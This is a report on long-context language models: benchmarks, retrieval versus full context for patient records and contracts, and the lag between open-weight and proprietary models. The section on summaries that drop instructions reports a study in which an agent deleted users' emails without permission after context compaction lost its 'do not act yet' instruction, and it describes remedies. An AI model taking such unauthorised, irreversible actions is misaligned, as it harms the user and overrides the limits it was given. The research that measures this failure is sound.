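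Tests that use real documents have their own drawbacks. Five AI models drafted the questions and answers for LongBench Pro, which human experts then checked and corrected. Those same five models finished among the top six on the benchmark. The researchers had picked strong models for the job, which may explain the result, but the models may also find questions in their own style easier.

Another problem is that a model may already know the subject, as with *The Great Gatsby*. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a guessing game. A program simulating an AI agent searches for a hidden Pokémon, using search tools and receiving clues after each guess. The tested model reads the record of the search, up to four million tokens long, and answers questions about it. In a second version, codes such as "Item_84" replace all the names and attributes.

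When asked to identify the hidden Pokémon by combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 30% to 40% of the time on shorter records. On the version with codes, it and nearly every other model scored close to zero. Both versions contain enough information to find the answer, so the models had probably been relying on what they already knew about Pokémon. This is a good reason to keep some artificial tests alongside realistic ones.

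The gap between open-weight and proprietary models was larger here. The open-weight models started lower, and their scores were negligible by a million tokens, while the proprietary Grok-4.1 still scored above 50 at two million. However, most of the open-weight models were small, and the group did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The proprietary GPT-4.1 also did poorly, falling below 30 at a million tokens.

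Fang and colleagues found that the total length of a record mattered less than how much of it the model needed to answer the question. In records of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time when the evidence was spread over about 540 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 47% at about 2,000 tokens, 36% at 3,000 and 25% at 11,400. These are only four averages for one model, and the questions differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the drop in LongBench Pro when the evidence was spread across a document. A question about one clause in a long contract is likely to be much easier than one about every clause in it.

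### Models released since these tests

The newest models in LEAPS are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newest models in ATLAS are a few months older. None of the five benchmarks has results for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Claude Fable 5.2.

A single new version can change a model's results a great deal. Over ATLAS's full range, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.9 and Opus 4.6 scored 70.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 27.6 without reasoning and V4-Pro scored 59.1 with it, although V4-Pro also has a much larger context window. The published gap between open-weight and proprietary models dates from the first half of 2026, so newer models of either kind may have changed it.

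Independent results would be especially useful for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because its heavily compressed cache could make exact details harder to recover. Running ATLAS on the model would take about 1.7 billion input tokens. A shortened version, using only the 128,000-token inputs and the mixed set, takes about a seventh as many tokens and ranks models in nearly the same order, but it cannot detect a collapse in performance on longer inputs.

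## What long context changes in medicine, law, code and other specialist work

A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about a patient can fine-tune the model on the patient's record, search the record and send only the passages found (retrieval), or send the whole record with each question. Law firms have the same choice with contracts, and software teams with code.

### Training, retrieval and full context

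Low-rank adaptation, the usual way to fine-tune a model with less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, say this reduces the number of trainable weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Fine-tuning is good for teaching a model habits, such as how to lay out a discharge letter, but the model may barely learn a fact that appears in only one document. According to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), models recall facts from their weights less reliably than they read them from the context window, and they invent more when they answer from memory.

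For retrieval, a program first cuts documents into passages. A keyword method such as BM25 ranks the passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. A dense method uses a second model to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. This lets "heart attack" match "myocardial infarction". The language model then receives only the highest-ranked passages. Guruprakash and Krithika warn that if the search picks the wrong passages, the model will quote those passages faithfully.

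Sending everything requires neither training nor an index, but the model has to find and connect the evidence itself.

| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Many examples, into the weights | The question and the passages found | The question and every document |
| Cost | A training run, then short inputs | An index to build and maintain, then short inputs | The full length of the documents for every request, less any discount for caching |
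| Updating | Train again | Replace the document in the index | Send the new version |
| Typical failure | The model misremembers, or repeats an outdated fact without a source | The search misses a passage that matters | The model overlooks or confuses something it was given |

### A corrected allergy in a 150,000-token record

Suppose a patient's record is 150,000 tokens long, with the oldest notes first. At token 20,000 a nurse writes "penicillin allergy: rash". At token 60,000 a specialist writes "tolerated full dose of amoxicillin, label removed". Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the second note cancels the first. A doctor now asks whether the patient can have penicillin.

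If the hospital had fine-tuned the model on the record, the model might have learned one note, both or neither. It would not be able to reliably identify which note was later, and the hospital could not simply delete the outdated note from the model.

If the record is too long for the model, the program has to cut it, and the model's answer depends on which part is cut. Keeping the newest 120,000 tokens removes the allergy entry but keeps the correction, which does little harm. Keeping the newest 60,000 removes both, so the model would find no allergy and be right only by luck, since it would give the same answer for a patient with a real allergy. Keeping 30,000 tokens from each end removes the correction but keeps the allergy entry, so the model wrongly advises against penicillin.

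Retrieval can make the same mistake even when the whole record is available, because only the nurse's note shares the word "penicillin" with the question. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for reorganising patient records, describes this problem with retracted diagnoses, which can still closely match the question but should not be presented as current.

With the full record, the model receives both notes. It still has to find the second one among 150,000 tokens, identify amoxicillin as a penicillin and give the later note priority.

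Sending the full record can cost less than retrieval when a doctor asks several questions. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, $3 per million input tokens, the record costs $0.45 to send, while 50 retrieved passages of 1,000 tokens each cost $0.15. But the next question can reuse the cached record for $0.045, whereas a new search usually returns different passages at the full price. Ten questions would therefore cost about $0.86 with the whole record and $1.50 with retrieval. If each search sent only 15 passages of about 500 tokens, retrieval would be cheaper again, at about $0.23 for ten questions.

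### Patient records

Many real records are too long for any model. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) uses 63,878 notes on 68 Stanford patients, who had between 102 and 9,319 notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient. Physicians checked them, and the researchers kept 508.

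Nine models, three of them open-weight, answered the questions in several set-ups. Two set-ups gave the model the newest notes, up to either its own context limit or 180,000 tokens. Two others gave it the top 50 passages from either a keyword search or a dense search. The two Claude models also answered in an agentic set-up, where they searched the notes over several steps.

The main measure was recall, the share of facts in the checked answer that the model's answer also contained. With the newest notes filling the context window, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.5-27B performed comparably, each scoring about 74%.

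The models rarely made things up. In a sample, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers. Their main failure was leaving things out, which a doctor can't detect without rereading the record. Some apparent omissions reflected differences of opinion about what a good answer includes. When physicians approved alternative answers to 87 of the questions and the researchers scored each response against the closest one, recall rose by 12 percentage points.

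Dense retrieval matched or beat reading the newest notes while using 69% fewer tokens. For one patient with a cough, it found a 2019 lung test showing severe obstruction, which Claude Opus 4.7 had missed when reading the newest notes. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each method lost on two kinds of harder question.

| Method | Loss when the answer combined several visits | Loss when some evidence was over 180,000 tokens back |
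|---|---|---|
| Newest notes, full window | 12 | 16 |
| Newest 180,000 tokens | 10 | 25 |
| Keyword search | 14 | No significant loss |
| Dense search | 13 | No significant loss |
| Agentic search | 20 | No significant loss |

Searching solved the problem of old evidence but did not help models combine evidence from different visits. Identifying the corrected allergy requires combining two notes. The benchmark also counts every fact equally, so missing the correction lowers a model's score no more than missing a minor detail.

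Many of these records exceeded the models' context windows, so the study compares retrieval mostly with truncation. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, used shorter records and could compare retrieval with giving the model the full record. They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. In their longest set, the records averaged 46,000 tokens and reached 131,000. On records of more than 8,000 tokens in that set, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50 for correctness with the full record in context and 61 with ten retrieved passages.

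Which method did better depended on the type of question. On 185 questions about several notes, retrieval gave the better answer 48% of the time and full context 42%. On the 41 of these that concerned changes over time, a group that includes the allergy question, full context gave the better answer to 22 and retrieval to 15. A difference of seven questions is weak evidence.

Their search method also shows how a correction can drop out of the results. It runs a keyword search and a dense search, and a passage in position *r* on either list scores 1/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is a constant, often 60. If the specialist's note comes fifth in the dense search but is missing from the keyword list, it scores 1/65, or 0.015. A vaguely related passage that comes 20th on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and ranks higher.

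Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, asked four open-weight models 1,000 questions about 100 patient histories averaging 35,000 tokens. Retrieving passages from past visits generally worked better than supplying the whole history, and supplying only the newest visits worked worst when the evidence was old. For 286 questions, the history did not support the premise, as when a doctor asks how a patient reacted to amoxicillin but the history records no reaction. Models that did well on ordinary questions often failed to reject these.

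Medical fine-tuning did not help in AlMannaa's tests. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model made from Qwen2.5-7B, was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary version on open-ended questions.

### Contracts

Legal research has fewer comparisons on long documents. In ContractNLI, a common test, the model reads a contract and a statement, then decides whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested open-weight models on it because legal inspectors often handle confidential files and have no labelled examples for training. Gemma 4 26B was right 81.2% of the time without specialist training.

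*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) lists a slightly higher published result, 83.4%, for SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text. The two figures come from separate studies, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that legal training helps.

The same study found no real difference between keyword and dense search, which averaged 37.1% and 36.8% accuracy across three legal tasks. At Stanford, dense search was consistently better. This may be because contracts tend to repeat their defined terms exactly, while doctors use many words for the same condition. The legal study also used a much smaller model to produce its vectors.

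Neither result covers the legal equivalent of the corrected allergy, such as a third amendment that changes a contract's notice period from 30 days to 90. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), from a company that indexes legal documents, points out that ContractNLI and similar tests treat each contract separately, so they cannot show whether a system would find such an amendment.

### The case against long context

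Like programmers, AI coding agents use search to find their way around large codebases. *ContextBench* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that simple search commands recover much of the code an agent needs, while more elaborate retrieval systems can do worse.

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to nearly everything people use long context windows for. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, usually limiting the context to 16,000 to 48,000 tokens.

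The method has two parts. First, the program stores long documents as files instead of putting them in the context. The model searches the files for a word or phrase, then reads up to about 8,000 characters around a match. The second part, called compaction, begins when the conversation approaches the context limit. The model writes itself a brief containing the task, its plan and any facts it still needs, and the program starts a new conversation with only the original task and the brief.

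Seven of the benchmarks have long inputs. The table compares scores from placing the input directly in the context with scores from the short-context method. The limit was 48,000 tokens for the needle test and 16,000 for the others.

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude, full input | Claude, short context | GPT, full input | GPT, short context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (mixed documents) | 503 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
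| LOONG (legal cases, financial reports, papers) | 1,600 | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (sets of reports) | 100 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 125 | 60.0 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 |
| RULER | not given | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (scattered numbers) | 192 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 550 | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

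Models seldom needed compaction on these tasks, because searching alone kept the context short.

The largest gains come from unfair comparisons with full reading. BABILong's inputs have five lengths, from 64,000 to one million tokens. If the questions are spread evenly over these lengths, the full texts total more than 200 million tokens, but the full-input runs processed only about 70 million, so the models can't have read all the text. RULER's inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens also exceeded Claude's 200,000-token window.

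LOONG and AA-LCR are better tests because their inputs fit in the context window, but on both, the short-context runs used much more computation per question. On LOONG, Claude wrote about 200 tokens per question with the full input and about 4,200 with the short-context method, so some of its nine-point gain may come from the extra computation. A fairer test would have let the model reason for just as long with the full input.

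The other six benchmarks test tasks that take many actions, such as fixing software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. Claude solved 70.0% with its full history, 74.8% with a limit of 24,000 tokens and 68.8% with a limit of 16,000. GPT solved 84.4% with its full history and 84.6% with a limit of 16,000. Across all six benchmarks and every limit, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. When the history was compacted after every action, Claude still solved 70.2% of the SWE-bench problems and GPT solved 82.4%.

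Several open-weight models were less tolerant of short contexts. Belcak and colleagues ran five of them in compressed form on the same 500 problems.

| Model | Full history | 32,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 53.0% | 40.4% | 3.6% |

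Qwen3 Coder Next wrote so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

Shorter context windows save money for anyone who runs the models. On rented Nvidia H100 processors, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen3 Coder Next. The savings reported for the two proprietary models, up to 233-fold, are estimates that assume their developers would cut prices by about 80% for short contexts. At list prices, the 16,000-token limit reduced the cost of running LOONG with Claude from $1,368 to $502, but raised the cost of running SWE-bench with GPT from $168 to $203 because the model had to write summaries and reread files.

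### When the evidence is everywhere

Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may benefit from long context, such as when an agent tosses a coin many times and must later report one particular toss. No short summary can hold every result, so they propose saving the full history in a file that the agent can search. They also point out that, in theory, a computer can solve any solvable problem while looking at only a small piece of the data at a time.

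That argument shows what is possible, but not how much computation it takes or how reliable the results are. If a question depends on all 150,000 tokens of a record, the model still has to read them all in pieces, and its notes must keep every detail that matters later. Searching also requires knowing what to look for. A doctor who asks for all of a patient's drug reactions needs the model to search for "amoxicillin" as well as "allergy".

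The evidence for short contexts is weakest on tasks that combine information from many places. On FRAMES, where each answer combines facts from two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, both models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower at every short limit. The Stanford agents lost the most recall when answers combined several visits, although their search tool matched only keywords and Claude Opus 4.7 took only four steps on average. None of the 13 benchmarks resembles the pattern-learning tasks in LEAPS, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games, where a search can't find the player's style in a single passage.

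### Summaries that drop instructions

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, can also lose the user's instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent based on the open-weight gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. After 100,000 tokens the program compacted the conversation, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

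The researchers then inserted 15 such instructions into 50 long conversations in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. On average the summaries kept only 17% of them. Instructions about how to carry out a task were the most likely to disappear. Stronger phrasing helped somewhat, as did summarising earlier. One set-up kept about 90% of the instructions when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long.

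Belcak's method partly avoids this problem because each new conversation starts with the original task. But that does not cover instructions the user adds later. If a doctor tells an assistant halfway through a session not to suggest penicillins until the allergy clinic has replied, that instruction carries over to the next conversation only if the model includes it in its summary.

Wang and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the program adds to every summary. The list included over 90% of the instructions in all three settings, and models then followed them 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction.

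### Confidential records and local models

AlMannaa and colleagues used only open-weight models so that no patient data went to an outside company. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a paper on extracting terms from contracts, lists other problems that legal teams have with outside services: security reviews, unpredictable costs, and models that change or disappear. A law firm that has tested a downloaded model can keep using that version.

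However, confidentiality does not always require open weights. The Stanford researchers ran Claude, GPT and Gemini on patient notes through secure services approved for health data. An institution can trust a supplier in this way, or run its own model and secure the machines itself.

The hardware needed depends mainly on the size of the model. Belcak and colleagues used sixteen H100s to serve Kimi K2.6 or GLM 5.2, which costs about $540,000 a year at their rental price of $3.85 an hour each. Qwen3.5-27B matched Kimi K2.6 on the Stanford questions. Its weights take up about 54 gigabytes, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte processor, which costs about $34,000 a year at the same rate. Belcak's team also ran compressed models of similar size on a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, although several took about twice as long per token with long contexts.

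The 150,000-token record would need a 79-gigabyte key-value cache with MPT-7B's design, but only a 7-gigabyte one with Falcon-H1-7B's.

The institution also needs staff to keep the software running, index new documents, control who can search which records, and test each change. Small failures can take up much of their time. In the comparison of small models on legal tasks, a program could not interpret 16% of Nemotron-9B's answers because they matched none of the permitted labels.

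### Adapting a model to Arabic

Adapting a model to another language can take far more training than adapting it to a profession. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-H1 Arabic in three versions, with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2026) reports training on about 300 billion tokens, in nearly equal parts Arabic, English and other material. That is almost 7,000 times as much text as MosaicML used to fine-tune MPT-30B-Instruct. The developers filtered the Arabic text for quality and added more text in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects, because models trained mostly on formal Arabic handle everyday speech poorly.

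The smallest version accepts 128,000 tokens and the other two 256,000, up from 32,000 in the previous Arabic model. Fine-tuning included long examples to teach the models to use the longer context. On a general test of Arabic, the three versions scored about 62%, 72% and 75%, and the largest beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model twice its size. Scores on dialects improved less with size, and the 34-billion-parameter version scored about 53%, no better than the 7-billion one.

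Boussaha and colleagues recommend the largest version for legal analysis and medical summaries, but their announcement includes no results on long documents. They warn that performance may decline at extreme lengths and say that professionals should check medical, legal and financial answers.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows why models should be tested on long records before use. On patient records of up to 27,000 tokens, Llama-Poro-2-70B, a version of Llama adapted to Finnish, was right 92.6% of the time for the shortest quarter and 6.2% for the longest, which exceeded its input limit. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%.

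Few specialist models built on MPT appear to have been published. The projects Databricks singled out in 2023 were general tools for images, chat and running models on laptops, and the medical and legal studies described here mostly use newer families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Private specialist models may well exist, since MosaicML's business was training models on customers' own data, and those customers did not have to publish the results.

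## Open and proprietary models as research tools, from Falcon to today

Falcon was one of MPT's competitors in 2023. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), called the largest version one of the three best language models in the world, along with two proprietary models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. If TII was right, researchers could download the weights of a model that performed close to the best available.

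### Falcon and its web text

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, describe three sizes.

| | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Processors used for training | 384 | 384 | 4,096 |
| Training computation (Falcon-7B = 1) | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | TII's own |

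Most of the training text came from RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages that TII built for the purpose. TII filtered the pages and removed duplicates, which left about five trillion tokens of English. Unlike MosaicML, TII used each document only once, because large models tend to memorise repeated text.

TII found that models of one and three billion parameters trained only on well-filtered web text could outperform those trained on hand-picked collections of books, papers and other sources, which many developers had believed a strong model needed. Adding such collections to good web data sometimes made the results worse.

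Relying on the web also had disadvantages. Only 3% of Falcon-180B's training text was code, and TII recommended using much more code in future models. It suspected that a shortage of technical sources had lowered Falcon's scores on exam questions.

TII trained all three models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, a quarter of MPT-30B's context. It had enough long text to train on longer sequences, since more than 13% of RefinedWeb's tokens came from documents of over 8,000 tokens. TII published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the dataset, for other researchers to use.

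### Falcon-180B against PaLM-2 and GPT-4

TII compared Falcon-180B with PaLM-2 Large on sixteen tasks, most of which OpenAI had used to test GPT-3. The tasks include completing everyday sentences, answering school science questions and judging whether one statement follows from another. TII gave Falcon one worked example before each question and took PaLM-2's scores from Google's report. Falcon averaged 77.1 and PaLM-2 Large averaged 77.5.

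The two models differed more on individual tasks than on average. Falcon scored higher on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions (64.2 to PaLM-2 Large's 58.5). It scored lower on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam (56.7 to 62.3), and on ANLI, where the model must decide whether a short text supports a statement (57.6 to 67.9). RACE and ANLI are closer than most of the other tasks to working with documents, so the average probably overstates Falcon's usefulness for document-based research.

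The comparison with OpenAI's models used the first four tasks in this table. TII reported HumanEval, a set of programming problems, separately.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday events) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
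| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

On the first four tasks, Falcon scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as TII claimed. On MMLU, though, it was less than a point above GPT-3.5 and 16 points below GPT-4, and in programming it was well below both.

### Why the 2023 scores were fragile

For multiple-choice questions, TII's test program calculated the probability that Falcon assigned to each option and counted the most probable as the model's answer, instead of having it write one. The program could list the options in the prompt or leave them out.

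Including the list raised Falcon-180B's score on ARC-Challenge from 63.7% to 83.5%, but lowered the small Falcon-7B's from 44.5% to 27.4%. By comparison, Falcon-180B would need to gain only about six points on a single task to match PaLM-2 Large's sixteen-task average.

TII tried to reproduce the conditions of each earlier test, but most papers don't include their prompts, so it sometimes had to guess. Some differences were known, such as on ARC-Challenge, where OpenAI had given its models 25 worked examples and TII gave Falcon two.

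Google and OpenAI had also published little about how they built their models. TII relied on a CNBC report for PaLM-2's size and on leaks for GPT-4's. It concluded that GPT-4 had probably used four to five times as much training computation as Falcon-180B, which would explain much of GPT-4's lead, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the estimate.

MosaicML's comparisons for MPT-30B had similar problems. According to Databricks, the model beat GPT-3 on six of nine measures with 17% as many parameters, but MosaicML copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's original paper. MPT-30B did slightly worse than Falcon-40B on text tasks, which is unsurprising because TII used 27% more computation to train its model. MPT-30B did much better at programming.

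MosaicML's own HumanEval score for Falcon-40B-Instruct was much lower than the one reported by WizardCoder's developers, who were evaluating their own coding model. MosaicML disclosed the discrepancy and asked readers to suggest better ways of prompting Falcon. It had used the same prompts and software for every model, but such a test may not be fair if the prompts suit one model better than another.

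The research group Epoch AI has since scored these models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. MPT-30B scores 99.9, Falcon-40B 103.5 and the first version of GPT-4 126.0. The margins of error for MPT and Falcon overlap, so the index does not clearly separate them, but GPT-4 was far ahead of both.

Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to what people want from an assistant. TII fine-tuned several versions of Falcon-40B and had 15 people rate the answers to 250 requests without knowing which version produced them. The version with the highest score on SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, got the lowest ratings.

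### The gap in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the time between the public release of its weights and the release of the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

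Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, scored 323 and was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5. Ergo is the leading American open-weight model on this index, so its longer lag matters to organisations that cannot or will not use Chinese models.

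The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found that open models lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average gap on its index was 8 points, compared with 22 points between Falcon-40B and the first GPT-4. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. At the rate proprietary models were improving, that lag meant they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could.

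### Why the estimates differ

Raschka and Epoch AI disagree partly because they count different days. Raschka's headline figures measure the lag on release day, when an open-weight model is most competitive, whereas Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in its period. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag grew to nearly 195 days and averaged about 145 days, or almost five months.

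Epoch AI's definition of catching up is also lenient. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older proprietary one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag would be six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months, but that figure covered nearly three years, so the increase to four months is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling behind.

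The choice of index also affects the measured lag. When *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew a graph of the lag using Epoch AI's index instead of Artificial Analysis's, the curve had a noticeably different shape.

The lag differs more between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. It warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low, both for this reason and because leading companies do not release all their best models.

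Amazon's results for Ergo show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Amazon (2026) reports 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for Ergo and about 71 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of Ergo's training data, Opus 5.5 led with 85.3, followed by Astra at 80.8, Ergo at 65.4 and Kimi at 58.6. Ergo may have beaten Kimi on these tasks partly because Amazon chose them, but that would not explain why Ergo trails Opus 5.5 and Astra by at least 15 points.

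The gap also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind at understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

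For scientists, the most relevant result may be Amazon's on Terminal-Bench Science, where Astra scored 67.9, Opus 5.5 61.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. In Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 led in building websites but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of them. A research group can't use a single lag in months to work out how much it would lose by using open weights for its own work.

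### What each kind of access allows

The strongest model is not always the most useful one for research. Some experiments are impossible without the weights, whatever the model's scores.

| Research task | With downloaded weights | Through a proprietary service |
|---|---|---|
| Studying internal activations | Researchers can record and change them | Users normally see only the output, sometimes with token probabilities |
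| Retraining | Any method the researchers can afford | Only the methods that the provider offers |
| Fixing a version | Researchers keep a copy | The provider decides how long a version stays available |
| Running private data | The data can stay on the institution's machines | The data goes to the provider under a contract |
| Using the strongest system | Usually some months behind | Immediate, except for models the developer does not release |

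**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes a text. Suppose a model reads the patient record with the corrected penicillin allergy and still advises against penicillin. A researcher with the weights can check whether any attention head attended to the specialist's correction as the model answered. They can also replace the activations for that note with those from a different note and see whether the answer changes. These tests can help show whether the model missed the correction or found it and failed to use it.

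A user of a proprietary service can delete the note and compare the answers, a useful experiment that does not show what happened inside the model. Some services also provide the probabilities of possible tokens. An outside research group tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API with the same software that TII used for Falcon, and Almazrouei and colleagues considered this their fairest comparison.

**Retraining** with downloaded weights can mean anything from low-rank adaptation to changing the model's design. Cerebras researchers, for example, needed both the weights and the code to rescale MPT's attention penalties. Adjusting all the weights takes much more memory than running the model. Training Falcon-180B with TII's software took at least 765 gigabytes per copy of the model, even with part of the load shared between copies, compared with about 360 gigabytes for the weights alone.

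Proprietary providers sell some forms of retraining. Amazon (2025) introduced Nova Forge, a service that lets customers add their own data at an early stage of training Amazon's Nova models. This changes the model more deeply than fine-tuning a finished one, and customers don't have to build a training system. Amazon's term for this, "open training", refers to access to the training process rather than publication of the model. Researchers can test a new training method only if the service supports it.

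Keeping to a fixed version matters because one product name can cover several models. Epoch AI's index lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.0 and the June version at 121.8. The margins of error overlap, so the later version may not have been worse, but if a researcher reported results for "GPT-4" without a date, readers couldn't tell which model was tested.

Mozilla says that proprietary providers' default protections for private data include security certification, support for US health-privacy rules and agreements not to retain data. A small clinic may be safer with a contract that includes these protections than with a server that nobody maintains.

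A research group can use both proprietary and open-weight models. It could use a proprietary model to find out whether a task is possible, then study an open-weight model that performs well enough. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half of the developers used both kinds.

### Who can run an open-weight model

Even when anyone can download a model's weights, running the model can require substantial hardware. MPT-30B fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or on one with 40 gigabytes at eight bits per weight. Falcon-40B needed at least two GPUs, and Falcon-180B typically needed eight with 80 gigabytes each.

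Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 times as many as MPT-30B. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, so the weights alone would fill twenty 80-gigabyte processors. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors, which would cost about $2.2 million a year at the rental price Belcak and colleagues used. Few university departments could pay that, and most would be better off sending requests to a service.

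Compression helps less than it used to. Users could shrink MPT-30B's files to about a third of their size, but Moonshot already publishes K3 at an average of about 4.5 bits per weight, which leaves much less room for further compression.

**Smaller models** suit many users better. Falcon-7B could run on an Apple laptop in 2023, and newer models of similar size are far more capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one processor was 23 points below. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the best proprietary one. An institution that wants to run its own model may therefore give up more capability because of its hardware budget than because it chose open weights.

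That loss varies by task. On the Stanford questions about patient records, a model small enough to run on one processor did as well as Kimi K2.6.

With rented hosting, users don't need their own hardware. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens. Users can switch hosts if one closes or raises its prices. But they still have to send their documents to an outside company, and most hosts return only text.

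Researchers can avoid these limits by running their own copy of the model on rented processors. They can then study activations and choose the software, but they pay by the hour even when the model is idle.

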